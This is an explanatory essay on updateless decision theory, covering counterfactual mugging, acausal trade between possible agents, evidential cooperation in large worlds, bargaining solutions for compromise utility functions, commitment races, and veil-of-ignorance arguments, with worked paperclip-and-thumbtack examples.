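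The usual reply is that anyone who heard about the game before the toss would want to be bound to pay. In Nesov's original version, where the stake is $100, they could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they refused. An agent that would sign such a contract, but refuses to pay when nobody has offered it one, has preferences that conflict over time. It has a reason to spend money on binding itself, or to rewrite its own code. A UDT agent has no such reason, because it already acts as it would have committed itself to act.

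How much CDT and EDT agents would pay to commit themselves depends on when they get the chance. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would commit only before the predictor has studied it. After that it would refuse, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. An EDT agent would commit at any point until it learns how the coin landed.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski treats this kind of consistency as a matter of trust between an agent's selves at different times. An agent that expects its later self to refuse can't trust that self with the decision. Someone who distinguishes good dispositions from right acts, as MacAskill does, can accept this drawback.

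Another of Nesov's critics argued that choosing a program before the toss and choosing one afterwards are different problems. The best program to write before the toss is one that pays, while the best one to write afterwards keeps the money and, if similar offers are likely in future, becomes trustworthy from then on. Nesov answered that any program someone could write after the toss could also have been written before it, as an instruction to follow if the coin landed that way. That is true, so the earlier standpoint has no fewer options, but it doesn't explain why an agent that now knows more should keep choosing from that standpoint.

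Paying seems more natural in an everyday case. A company is selling the last two tickets in a draw for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Readers who discussed the case thought that you should pay him. But you will see Bob again, and you want him to keep doing you such favours. He also might have given you the winnings even if you were someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without these features, the only argument for paying is that it is a good policy.

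In one variant, the policy of paying makes money however the coin lands. The predictor asks the agent for $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, then gives it $1,000,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only what its payment causes will refuse both times and get nothing. A UDT agent always ends up with $999,995. This is a good argument for caring about what one would have done in other circumstances, but it is weaker support for paying in the original puzzle, where an agent that is asked to pay ends up $5 poorer.

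### The choice of prior

Someone could also accept the policy standpoint but object that it may not favour paying. A reader imagined a rival predictor who gives money to people who would have refused to pay the first one. If the rival's prize is also $1,000,000, and p is the prior probability that the agent meets the rival instead of the original predictor, then paying is worth $499,997.50 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000,000 × p, so refusing is better if p is above about one in three. A UDT agent still has to count the rival after meeting the original predictor, because it uses the probabilities it had before the meeting.

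Other readers replied that one can just as easily imagine a third predictor who rewards people for being willing to pay. If this predictor is as likely as the rival, the two cancel out and UDT again recommends paying. That prior seems reasonable, but the exchange shows that whether UDT recommends paying depends on the agent's prior. Two UDT agents with different priors can respond differently to the same coin flip and the same offer, and the theory doesn't specify which prior is right.

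In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track, and lists open problems. One is that people seem to have "indexical" values, meaning they care specially about whoever they happen to be. The function U(w, f) scores whole worlds, so it cannot represent such a preference. For example, someone who cares only about the person now being asked for $5 may have no reason to mind what would have happened on tails.

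### Sharing 100 units across a coin toss

The two selves in a counterfactual mugging both want money, but the calculation doesn't require them to have the same goal. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether agent A or agent B will exist. On heads, someone builds A and gives it 100 units of material. On tails, someone builds B instead and gives it the 100 units. Either agent can turn one unit into one paperclip or one thumbtack. Each agent could follow a policy of spending part of its material on what the other would have wanted.

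If A's utility equals the number of paperclips, A gains nothing from the trade. When both agents keep everything, A expects 0.5 × 100 = 50 paperclips. When both give away half, there are 50 paperclips whether the coin lands heads or tails, so A again expects 50. Any other share gives the same result, because each paperclip A gives up on heads gets it only one on tails, which is equally likely. The same is true for B.

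Now suppose that each agent has diminishing returns, and its utility is the square root of the number of items it wants. With no sharing, A has a utility of 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected utility is 5. If both agents share equally, there are 50 paperclips either way and A's utility is √50, or about 7.07. The same goes for B. The arrangement works like insurance, since each agent gives up material where it has plenty to get some where it would have had none.

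| Units the winner gives to the other's goal | Expected utility, if linear | Expected utility, if square root | Dependence needed, if square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.00 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 5.47 | 5% |
| 10 | 50 | 6.32 | 16% |
| 25 | 50 | 6.83 | 27% |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 41% |

The last column shows how much A's sharing must raise the probability that B would share. With an equal split, A's utility on heads falls from 10 to 7.07, a loss of 2.93, and A could gain 7.07 on tails. Heads and tails are equally likely, so A should share if doing so raises B's probability of sharing by more than 2.93/7.07, or 41 percentage points. The threshold is much lower for a token gift, because giving up the first unit lowers A's utility by only 0.05, while receiving one unit from B would raise it by 1. Two agents that can barely predict each other might therefore still exchange small gifts.

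Diminishing returns create gains from trade only if they apply within each world separately. If A and B both existed in distant places, and A's utility were the square root of all the paperclips anywhere, an equal exchange would leave the total at 100, so A would gain nothing.

An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no diminishing returns, so it needs another reason to trade, such as a difference in efficiency. Suppose that whichever agent exists can make three of the other's items from one unit, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. If both agents make their own product, A expects 50 paperclips. If both make the other's, A expects 0.5 × 300 = 150. Sharing is then worthwhile for A if it raises B's probability of sharing by more than 1/3, the same threshold as when both agents exist.

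Agents can also gain from trade when they disagree about the odds. If A thinks tails has a 60% chance and B thinks heads has a 60% chance, each expects 40 items from keeping everything and 60 from a complete swap, even with linear utility and equal efficiency. Sometimes one agent can also do the other a favour at almost no loss to itself, such as leaving alone a site it had no use for. Without some such source of gain, a promise to share only moves goods from one possible world to another.

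The coin in these examples is fair and the agents' positions are symmetrical, so equal terms are an obvious choice. If A had a 90% chance of being the one to exist, an equal split would lower its expected utility from 9 to 7.07. The two would then have to find other terms, and they could disagree about what those should be.

### Nesov's proposal

Nesov proposed trade of this kind in June 2009, in a discussion of Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. The axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility, holds that if someone prefers one outcome to another, they should also prefer a gamble with a chance of the first to the same gamble with the second in its place. What an agent wants in one possible world therefore shouldn't depend on what happens in the others. Nesov thought this was only an approximation, and that it would fail for agents that can work out what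 would have happened in other worlds, because "possible worlds can trade with each other".

In the example, a world could develop in two equally likely ways, one leading to agent A and the other to agent B. Each agent can produce some amount of what it values or a larger amount of what the other values. If each works for the other, both do better in expectation, as judged before the worlds diverge. Nesov argued that anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging should also accept this deal, since both exchange a real loss for a gain in a world that didn't come about.

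Dai reasoned that if two agents in different possible worlds should trade, perhaps all sufficiently intelligent agents in all possible worlds should do so, and act on a single compromise between their preferences. Nesov agreed, and suggested that an AI with alien goals might leave something for humans for the same reason.

One reader objected that A can't produce anything of value to B in a world that B isn't in. Nesov replied that people care about worlds without them, since hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in return for everyone else being tortured forever after their death. The reader conceded the point, but the trade then also requires B to value thumbtacks in worlds where B never exists. An agent that wants only to hold thumbtacks itself can't benefit from anything A makes, and many human desires are more like this than like a wish for as many thumbtacks as possible.

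Another reader said that Nesov had only moved the prisoner's dilemma into two possible worlds, without giving a new reason to cooperate. The structure is the same, because once A has the 100 units, it does best by keeping them, whatever B would have done. The reasons to cooperate have to be the familiar ones, that the two agents reason alike or that each can predict the other. Nesov accepted that each agent must be able to tell whether the other would keep to the deal.

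### Predicting an agent that never existed

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor knows what the agent would do and rewards it accordingly. A and B have no such predictor, so on heads A itself has to work out what B would have done on tails, including whether B would have shared only with an A that shares. A might be able to do this if both designs were recorded before the toss, because it could then read B's program just as one FairBot reads another's. If A knows only that some other agent might have existed, it has very little evidence about what that agent would have done.

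There are also a vast number of possible agents, with every sort of goal. One reader worried that each of them would therefore count for almost nothing. Nesov answered that an agent needs to consider only those that would help it in return, and that most of the rest are too ill-defined to trade with. Agents whose worlds shared a history until recently have the best chance of identifying each other. A coin toss between two known designs is about the most favourable case.

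The deal can fail even when A predicts B correctly. Suppose A simulates B and finds that B would share. If A treats this result as settled, it may as well keep all 100 units. B could foresee that A would reason this way, and would then not share. To avoid this, A would have to be updateless about the results of its own calculations as well as about what it observes. Dai counts this among the open problems, since nobody knows how to make such an agent work.

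The argument from consistency over time is also weaker here than in counterfactual mugging, where the person asked for $5 existed before the toss and would have agreed to the bet. A was built only after the coin landed, so keeping its material doesn't go against anything it ever planned or wanted. Demski does consider trust between agents at moments that don't belong to a single life, but A would need a reason to care about such trust.

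The remaining factor is A's prior, which depends on how A was created. If its designers gave it initial beliefs that leave the coin's outcome open, UDT requires A to weigh both outcomes equally, but A still counts only paperclips, because it is never uncertain about its own goal. If they instead built in the knowledge that the coin landed heads, P(w) is zero for every world that contains B, so A can follow UDT exactly and make 100 paperclips.

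## The shared goal that cooperating agents should pursue

In the paperclip and thumbtack game, agents A and B have one obvious way to cooperate. But when agents face many choices, or start from unequal positions, they can cooperate on many different terms, and they need to settle on the same ones. Two agents that are willing to help each other can still gain almost nothing if each insists on terms that favour itself.

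### A common exchange rate

Suppose A and B each work through ten jobs. On each job, an agent can make either one item of its own kind or several of the other's, and that number varies from job to job. Both agents are willing to cooperate, but each makes the other's items only when it can make more than five of them. If the number happens to be three on every job, as in the original game, both agents make only their own items and finish with 10 each. If each had made the other's items whenever the number was above one, they would have finished with 30 each.

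A smaller bias does less damage, but Oesterheld argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that any bias forgoes some gains. If both agents value their own items just 10% more highly, each will turn down jobs that offer 1.05 of the other's item instead of one of their own, even though both would be better off if both accepted.

The common rate can differ from one to one. Suppose both agents count a paperclip as worth two thumbtacks. A then makes thumbtacks whenever it can make more than two in place of a paperclip, and B makes paperclips whenever it can make more than half of one in place of a thumbtack. After that, no further exchange can benefit both. A could make more thumbtacks only by giving up at least one paperclip for every two thumbtacks it adds, and B would have to give up at least two thumbtacks to replace each of those paperclips.

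With three agents, the exchange rates also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose agent C wants staples. From one unit, A can make one paperclip or two thumbtacks, B can make one thumbtack or two staples, and C can make one staple or two paperclips. No two of them can trade, because A can help B but B can't help A, and the other pairs are similarly one-sided. If all three make the other item, each gets two of the item it wants instead of one. They miss this gain if A counts a paperclip as worth more than two thumbtacks, B counts a thumbtack as worth more than two staples, and C counts a staple as worth more than two paperclips. Together, those rates would make a paperclip worth more than eight paperclips, which is impossible if all three agents use the same set of relative values for the goods.

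Such a price list amounts to a compromise utility function, which is a weighted sum of the agents' own utility functions:

U* = w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B + w_C · U_C.

Each agent then does whatever adds most to U* where it is. Oesterheld supports using a weighted sum with a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise must rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every agent likes it at least as much, then the compromise must be a weighted sum. The theorem still allows each agent to use its own weights, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives a reason to share them. It proves that if all agents maximise the same sum, with a positive weight for everyone, no agent can gain without another losing. It also proves that if any two agents use different weights, some change would benefit some agents and harm none. The second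 result assumes that each agent can vary its trade-offs smoothly, and both assume that an agent's total utility is the sum of what each agent contributes to it.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's 2017 proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). The universe is probably very large, perhaps infinite, so it probably contains many agents that reason similarly about cooperation but have different goals. Some of them care about what happens far beyond their reach. Suppose an agent wants only to reduce suffering but lives where little is left. It could reduce suffering slightly more, or do a hundred times as much good for agents who value art and discovery. Far away, an art lover with plenty of art may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering easily. Neither can affect the other, but if they reason alike, each one's decision to help is evidence that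 the other helps too.

The large number of agents can make up for weak evidence. In the two-agent game, A's cooperation had to raise the chance of B's by more than 1/3. Now suppose there are a billion agents like A and a billion like B, and that A's cooperation makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate. A then expects 10 million more Bs to make 30 paperclips each, a gain of 300 million. It also expects 10 million more agents like itself to give up 10 paperclips each, a loss of 100 million, plus the negligible 10 that A gives up itself.

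A 1/3 threshold still applies, however, to the relative strength of the evidence. When the two kinds of agent are equally common, A should cooperate only if its choice is more than a third as strong evidence about the Bs as about its own kind. Suppose A's cooperation raised the chance of cooperation by one percentage point for each agent like itself but by only 0.2 points for each B. A would then expect 60 million more paperclips from the Bs and 100 million fewer from its own kind, so it should defect.

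So it matters whether agents correlate only with near-copies, who would mostly share their goals. Oesterheld doubts that they do, because agents with all kinds of goals can use the same decision theory, but he acknowledges that nobody has a formal theory that would settle the question. He also considers whether cooperating could be evidence that other agents defect. Hearing that one agent had cooperated would normally make people expect more cooperation elsewhere, though. There is also a mathematical limit to how far agents can tend to do the opposite of one another, because if A does the opposite of B and B does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same thing.

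### Treutlein's model

Treutlein models ECL as a game with n players in separate parts of the universe. Each player has a type, which specifies its goals and what it is able to do. Players know their own type but not the others', a situation game theorists call incomplete information. They get their probabilities for the other types from a prior they all share. A plan α says what each type does, and a player of type t expects utility

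EU_t(α) = u_{t,t}(α_t) + (n − 1) · Σ p(t′ | t) · u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}),

where the sum runs over all types t′. The first term is what the player does for its own goal. In the second, p(t′ | t) is the probability that another player has type t′, and u_{t′,t}(α_{t′}) is what a player of that type does for type t. When n is large, the second term dominates.

In the model, agents follow EDT, choose once and for all, and have goals that add up across places. The last assumption rules out goals such as raising average happiness across the universe or having some theorem proved at least once somewhere. Treutlein also assumes a finite number of agents, although an infinite universe is the most likely setting for ECL. He assumes a shared prior as well, which he considers unrealistic for humans.

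The gains from cooperation shrink when agents expect most others to share their goals. Treutlein works through a case with two types of agent, where utility is the square root of the resources spent on a goal. His formulas imply that the deal he considers raises each player's utility by 41% if players think half the others are of the other type, 5% if they think a quarter are, and 0.6% if they think a tenth are. The gains shrink proportionally less when utility is the logarithm of resources and there is a lot to share. With a billion units of resources, the same three beliefs give gains of 93%, 30% and 9%.

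Treutlein judges which plans are rational by adapting the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint probability distribution over everyone's choices. Any choice with a positive probability must have at least as high an expected utility, given that the agent makes it, as any alternative. If A and B are sure to choose alike in the paperclip game, each does better by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. (Treutlein gives defection a tiny probability and lets it shrink towards zero, because one can't calculate what would follow from a choice that has no chance of happening.)

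This test excludes very little. Treutlein proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. In the paperclip game, that includes 30 of each item, 35 paperclips with 15 thumbtacks, and mutual defection. Agents that reason this way still need a method for choosing among these outcomes.

### Ways to set the weights

The example in which a coin toss decides whether A or B will exist and receive 100 units also does not settle what terms the two should agree on. Suppose both have square-root utility and A has a 90% chance of being the one to exist. The same numbers describe a large universe where 90% of places belong to agents like A and 10% to agents like B, if both care about the average utility across places.

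The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal. Here it is 9 for A, which has a 90% chance of making 100 paperclips, and 1 for B. If they make a deal and both maximise the same weighted sum, whichever agent exists divides the material the same way, and the ratio of paperclips to thumbtacks is (w_A/w_B)².

The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Here that product is (U_A − 9)(U_B − 1).

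| Rule | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Weights by power (9 to 1) | 98.8 | 1.2 | 9.94 | 1.10 |
| Equal gains | 96.6 | 3.4 | 9.83 | 1.83 |
| Nash product | 91.6 | 8.4 | 9.57 | 2.89 |

A has no reason to accept equal weights, because it does better with no deal. Equal weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying B's utility function by ten wouldn't change B's preferences, but it would change the equal-weight deal from 50 of each item to about 1 paperclip and 99 thumbtacks. The rule of equal gains, which Oesterheld favours in some form, also depends on the choice of units, but it guarantees that both parties gain.

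In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) thinks that compromises inevitably reflect power, which he measures by each side's chance of winning if they fought over everything. In his example, one side wants to preserve wild ecosystems and the other wants to eliminate the animal suffering in them. Each has an even chance of total victory, worth 100, so each expects 50 from fighting. They might reach a deal worth 60 to each by keeping the species the ecologists care about most and removing much of the suffering elsewhere. Even if A and B agree to go by power, they still have to decide whether it should set the weights on their goals or their shares of the material. Weights of 9 to 1 leave B with barely more than it had without a deal, while dividing the material 90 to 10 gives A 9.49 and B 3.16.

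The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, because multiplying B's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still has the highest product. With many parties, it is also stable in the sense that if some keep what they have and the rest renegotiate by the same rule, nobody's share changes. Economists have also derived it from a model of ordinary bargaining, where two sides take turns making offers and face a small risk that talks will break down. Treutlein thinks these features could make it a focal point, an answer that agents pick because they expect others to pick it too. This is his judgement about psychology, and he doesn't have a proof that distant agents would converge on it.

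There is also disagreement about how the number of agents with each goal should count. The Nash product in the table gives A and B equal weight. If 90% and 10% are shares of a large population, Treutlein follows the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each type's gain to the power of its prior probability, so that splitting a type into two identical halves doesn't change the result. Under this rule, the agents make 97.4 paperclips and 2.6 thumbtacks, which gives A 9.87 and B 1.60.

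Another proposal is to rescale each agent's utility function to have the same variance across the possible outcomes, then choose the outcome with the highest total. Philosophers have also suggested this rescaling for people who are unsure of their own values. Treutlein shows that the proposal can leave an agent worse off than no deal. In his example, both players get 0 when each acts for itself, and their utilities already have the same variance. The outcome with the highest total gives one player 3 and the other −1.

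Sometimes no choice of weights singles out an outcome that benefits everyone. Oesterheld describes three people who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake, have different tastes, and never get tired of cake. They could redistribute the cake so that everyone is better off. But maximizing a weighted sum gives all of each flavor to the person whose weighted taste for it is strongest, so at least one person gets no cake. If people tie for a flavor, the sum is the same however they divide it between them. Treutlein concludes that agents should choose the outcome directly and then work out the weights from it.

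The timing matters too. In another of Oesterheld's examples, agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will be able to send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other, but all the cake will be of a single flavour, and they don't yet know which. If they fix equal weights today and the flavour is vanilla, agent 2 gets all 2.2 cakes and agent 1 gets nothing. Agent 1 would then prefer to reset the weights so that each sends cake to the other. If the flavours are equally likely, however, keeping today's weights is worth 2.2 to each agent in advance, resetting them is worth 1.8, and making no deal is worth 1.5. An updateless agent keeps today's weights even when they turn out badly for it. (Dai's compromise between agents in all possible worlds applies the same reasoning on a far larger scale.)

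### Threats and subgroups

The fairness of the Nash solution depends on its disagreement point. Treutlein usually chooses the outcome where everyone pursues their own goal. But an agent can improve its bargaining position by planning to do something more harmful if talks fail. In one of his examples, two players each get 3 by acting for themselves. The second player also has an action that lowers its own payoff to 2 and the first player's to −3. If that is the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first player does worse than if both had acted for themselves. Treutlein doubts that threats matter much in ECL, because nobody is there to make them, but he leaves the question open.

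A subgroup may also do better by leaving the others out. Suppose A, B and C each get 3 by working for themselves. A and B can help everyone, but C can do very little for the other two. The Nash solution for all three gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67. If A and B cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each and C gets 3.

In a harder case, A and B get 5 each by pursuing their separate goals, which happens to give C 15. If A and B instead pursue a goal they share, they can get 8 each, but C gets only 5. No deal can give C its original 15 and also give A and B enough to keep them from leaving. Treutlein proves that when goals add up across places, there is always some deal that no subgroup can improve on by leaving, provided that a subgroup that leaves has to expect the least helpful compromise the others might sensibly make. But such a deal may leave an agent, like C, with less than it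 would get if nobody cooperated. He therefore suggests a different disagreement point, based on what each agent could get if the others made the compromises that suited it least.

Oesterheld is more reluctant to exclude anyone. An agent that leaves out those who can't help it in return has some evidence that similar agents will leave it out for the same reason. Even if C can do nothing for A, agents that could help A may be deciding whether to help agents that, like A, can do nothing for them. This argument favours a large group, but it again depends on how far A's choice to exclude C correlates with the choices of other agents in quite different positions.

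### Different ideas of fairness

Agents could agree on all the facts and still prefer different rules. A gets 9.94 under power-weighting and 9.57 under the Nash product, so it has a reason to find power-weighting fair, while B has a reason to prefer the Nash product. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), warns of "superrationalizing", in which an agent is mistaken about which rule guides it. For example, people whose values are popular may decide that everyone should support whatever benefits the most value systems. They expect others to adopt this rule too, but their real rule is closer to "do what is convenient for people like me". Others who follow that real rule will do something else, so they won't provide the expected help.

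Differences in knowledge have a similar effect. Some value systems are rarer, or harder to understand or help, than others. If everyone supports only the most obvious projects, agents with rare values may lose by taking part, even though each project benefits most of the group. CLR suggests that agents choose simple rules that would spread the gains evenly if everyone followed them carefully, but agents with rare values would then have to trust strangers to do so.

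### Commitment races

Deliberate hard bargaining can do more damage than honest disagreement. In the paperclip game, each agent would like the deal that gives it 35 items and the other 15. Suppose each agent either insists on 35 or is flexible, and a flexible agent gives in to one that insists.

| | B is flexible | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 30 paperclips, 30 thumbtacks | 15 paperclips, 35 thumbtacks |
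| **A insists** | 35 paperclips, 15 thumbtacks | 10 paperclips, 10 thumbtacks |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. A does best by insisting if B is flexible, and by being flexible if B insists. If B will learn what A has done and choose its best response, A should commit to insisting, because B will then be flexible and get 15 rather than insist and get 10. B can reason the same way. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, each gets 10.

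Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, warned that agents could rush into commitments for this reason, sometimes with disastrous results. He was writing about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's earlier bad behaviour created their options. Such an agent gives in to a bully whenever it expects a better outcome from doing so, so others can gain by bullying it.

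The race can happen without any contact between A and B. If A thinks about B and concludes that B has probably committed already, A has a reason to give in. A may therefore prefer to commit before thinking about B, and B may likewise prefer to commit before thinking about A.

Updateless agents can still fail to cooperate. Each follows the policy its prior favours, whatever it later learns, and that policy may be to insist. If A thinks B will be flexible with probability q, whatever A does, then insisting is worth 35q + 10(1 − q) to A and being flexible is worth 30q + 15(1 − q). Insisting is better when q is above 1/2. If both agents start out 60% sure that the other will be flexible, both insist and get 10, even though both have followed UDT correctly.

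An updateless policy can still respond to evidence, so A could adopt a policy of finding out what B has done and insisting only if B is flexible. But if B can predict this policy, B will insist and get 35. An agent that responds to the other's commitment avoids a clash but is easier to exploit than one that ignores it. Which facts A should respond to depends on what it expects of other agents, and therefore on its prior. A can't avoid relying on its prior by looking at all the facts before deciding which to use, because the facts would already have influenced that decision.

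One proposed compromise is for agents to update on the results of their own reasoning but not on what they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking. They would miss some gains in cases like a counterfactual mugging decided by an unknown digit of pi instead of a coin, though this loss may be acceptable. But such an agent could still meet one that had committed early.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Getting better at Go helps a player beat humans, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents may get better at coordinating, but also at pressing for a larger share. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could solve the problem because an agent can resist pressure by committing before it simulates the other agent. In April 2025 its author reported a possibly fatal flaw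 in that argument, and now suggests only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

### Limiting the damage

A can discourage unfair demands without always refusing them. Suppose A considers 30 of each item fair, and B demands 35 thumbtacks and offers 15 paperclips. If A accepts with probability r and otherwise each gets 10, B expects 10 + 25r thumbtacks, which is less than 30 when r is below 0.8. If A accepts 79% of the time, B expects slightly less from its demand than from the fair split, and the two still reach a deal in most cases if B sincerely thinks its demand is fair. A then expects about 14 paperclips, compared with 10 if it always refused.

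The policy deters B only if B can predict it and hasn't already committed. A also needs to be confident in its own idea of fairness, because each agent could use the same method to penalise the other's. If both think they deserve a large share, they will sometimes lose a deal that both would have preferred to a clash.

Another approach is to let agents revise commitments they made when they had overlooked a possibility entirely, rather than merely thought it unlikely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose in *Open-minded updatelessness* that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its prior to include it, then reevaluate its commitments from that prior. Suppose A committed to insisting before it had considered that B might also be racing to commit. If A's revised prior makes B only 40% likely to be flexible, insisting is worth 20 and being flexible is worth 21, so A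 drops the commitment.

A could instead have set aside some probability from the start for possibilities it hadn't thought of. According to one defence of open-minded updatelessness, this would make bad commitments less likely, but the agent would still have to decide what to do once it thought of a specific possibility. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the approach and applies it to AI alignment. Open-mindedness addresses possibilities an agent has overlooked, but not those it has considered and misjudged. If A had considered from the start that B might race and thought it unlikely, open-mindedness would give A no reason to change its policy.

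Agents that can communicate could also agree on a delay before any commitment becomes binding. When the delay ends, each agent would confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had done. This would avoid some accidental clashes, but the agents might then race to decide how they would respond at the end of the delay.

A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. Suppose A and B each send a delegate to bargain for them. Before the bargaining starts, they agree that if both delegates insist, each agent will turn half its material into the other's item, so that both get 20 instead of 10. They change nothing else. If the delegates bargain as they would have without the agreement, neither agent is worse off, and both gain whenever there is a clash. But the delegates have to behave as though a clash still meant 10 each.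 If they take the milder outcome into account, insisting is always better than being flexible, so both insist every time and the agents get 20 each instead of the 30 they could have had.

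## Choosing without knowing which goals one will have

Under UDT, an agent chooses as though it didn't know which world it was in. It seems a little arbitrary that the agent may still use what it knows about its own goals, since these too could have been different. If it also ignored this knowledge, it would need a policy that was good for whichever goals it might have had, and it could end up serving many different goals.

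Standard UDT takes the agent's goals as fixed. In the sum Σ P(w) · U(w, f), the agent varies the policy f but scores every world with the same utility function U. In McAllister's formal version, whoever specifies the algorithm must supply U before the search for a policy begins. If a coin toss decides whether A or B will exist, A scores even the tails worlds, where B exists, by their paperclips rather than by what it would have wanted as B.

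### Veils of ignorance

Moral philosophers and economists have often tried to define fairness by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they were. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi independently imagined an observer who ranks societies while having an equal chance of occupying each position in them. An observer who maximises expected utility ranks the societies by average utility.

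In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) explains that Vickrey's observer doesn't know what income it will have but judges every income by its own preferences, while Harsanyi's also gives up its preferences and judges each position by the tastes of the person in it. Mongin doubts that Vickrey's observer is impartial enough to make a moral judgement, because it never takes anyone else's point of view.

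Ordinary UDT resembles Vickrey's veil more than Harsanyi's, because A chooses as if it didn't know its position but still values paperclips. The difference matters when the agents have unequal chances of existing. In the earlier example with square-root utility, where A has a 90% chance of being the one to exist, having no deal is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. Behind Harsanyi's veil, an observer with an even chance of having either goal would value having no deal at 5, the average. It would prefer an equal split of the material, which is worth 7.07 whichever goal it has. A would reject that split, however updateless it is, because it expects 9 without a deal.

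The philosopher John Rawls proposed a veil of ignorance that hides more than Harsanyi's. Harsanyi's observer knows what everyone wants and is ignorant only of which person it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's parties, who must agree on principles of justice for their society without knowing their class, talents, religion or values, or even the society's history. Rawls hid people's desires from the parties because an unjust society may have shaped those desires, as when segregation encourages racial prejudice, and he didn't want the principles to cater to them.

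| Chooser | Sets aside | Still uses |
|---|---|---|
| UDT agent | What it has observed | Its own goal and its prior |
| Vickrey's observer | Its own income | Its own preferences, and the range of incomes |
| Harsanyi's observer | Its whole identity, including its tastes | Everyone's tastes and circumstances |
| Rawls's parties | Their place, talents and values, and the facts about their society | General science, and the knowledge that they need rights, opportunities and income |

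Rawls's parties can still choose because rights and income are useful for almost any plan of life. Units of material are similarly useful to A and B. But Rawls was looking for terms on which citizens of one society could cooperate, and A and B don't belong to the same society.

None of these veils determines how much weight each goal should get. Mongin points out that ignorance of one's position doesn't logically require giving every position an equal chance, and Rawls thought the parties shouldn't use probabilities at all. Harsanyi's observer must also judge whether it is better to be A with 50 paperclips or B with 50 thumbtacks. Mongin argues that unless all observers make such comparisons in the same way, each ends up with its own weighted sum. Two agents could therefore both reason from behind the veil and arrive at different compromise utility functions.

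Nor does a veil give A a reason to step behind it. Critics of Rawls objected that an agreement nobody made can't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his answer, which is that the thought experiment helps people work out what follows from moral convictions they already hold. That is a good answer for someone who wants to be fair. A has no such convictions, and any reason it has to adopt Harsanyi's standpoint must come from paperclips. (Scott Alexander's argument that selfish agents would come to serve everyone's goals also uses a veil.)

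### A bargain before anyone exists

Acausal trade is trade between agents who can't affect each other. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) considers whether agents should disregard the fact that they exist and honour a deal among all possible values.

In another part of *Acausal trade*, he pictures every utility function as a disembodied soul that bargains before the universe begins. The souls could give all utility functions equal weight. But then a goal that almost certainly nobody will ever have would get as much weight as any other, right up to the point where its probability reached zero and its weight suddenly vanished. Armstrong therefore prefers to weight each function by the probability that an agent with that goal will exist:

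p_A · U_A + p_B · U_B.

In the 90% case, these are the weights by power, which leave B little better off than it would be with no deal. If B had only a one-in-a-million chance of existing, thumbtacks would get about a trillionth of the material.

Armstrong compares this with a bargain restricted to souls whose agents come into existence. U_B then counts only in worlds where B exists. In the coin-toss example, A and B never exist together, so A has no obligation to B and makes 100 paperclips. If B exists somewhere alongside A with probability q, A values each thumbtack at q paperclips. When A can make three thumbtacks in place of one paperclip, it makes thumbtacks if q is above 1/3.

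In the wider bargain, all agents would maximise one joint utility function. Armstrong sets it aside mainly because an agent that already exists gains nothing by joining. He contrasts this with Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, where an agent that thinks ahead has a financial motive to change how it decides. But if an agent learns about the mugging only when it learns how the coin landed, Armstrong thinks it has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck. Similarly, someone briefly unsure whether 17 × 19 is 323 should check before betting on it, rather than commit to a bet that made sense only while they were unsure.

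An agent can never agree early enough to a deal between possible goals, because by the time it can consider insuring itself against never existing, it already exists. Armstrong writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." He also asks how such varied agents could share a prior, and how much effort each should put into avoiding deals with logically impossible agents.

He allows some exceptions. If somebody had simulated A and B before the toss and let them negotiate, the simulated A would have benefited from a deal, and an A that couldn't tell whether it was the simulation might benefit from agreeing too. A would also have a motive to join a network of agents that punished outsiders. And if the other possible worlds were real and A cared about what happened in them, a deal would be ordinary acausal trade, like a deal with agents in distant parts of this universe.

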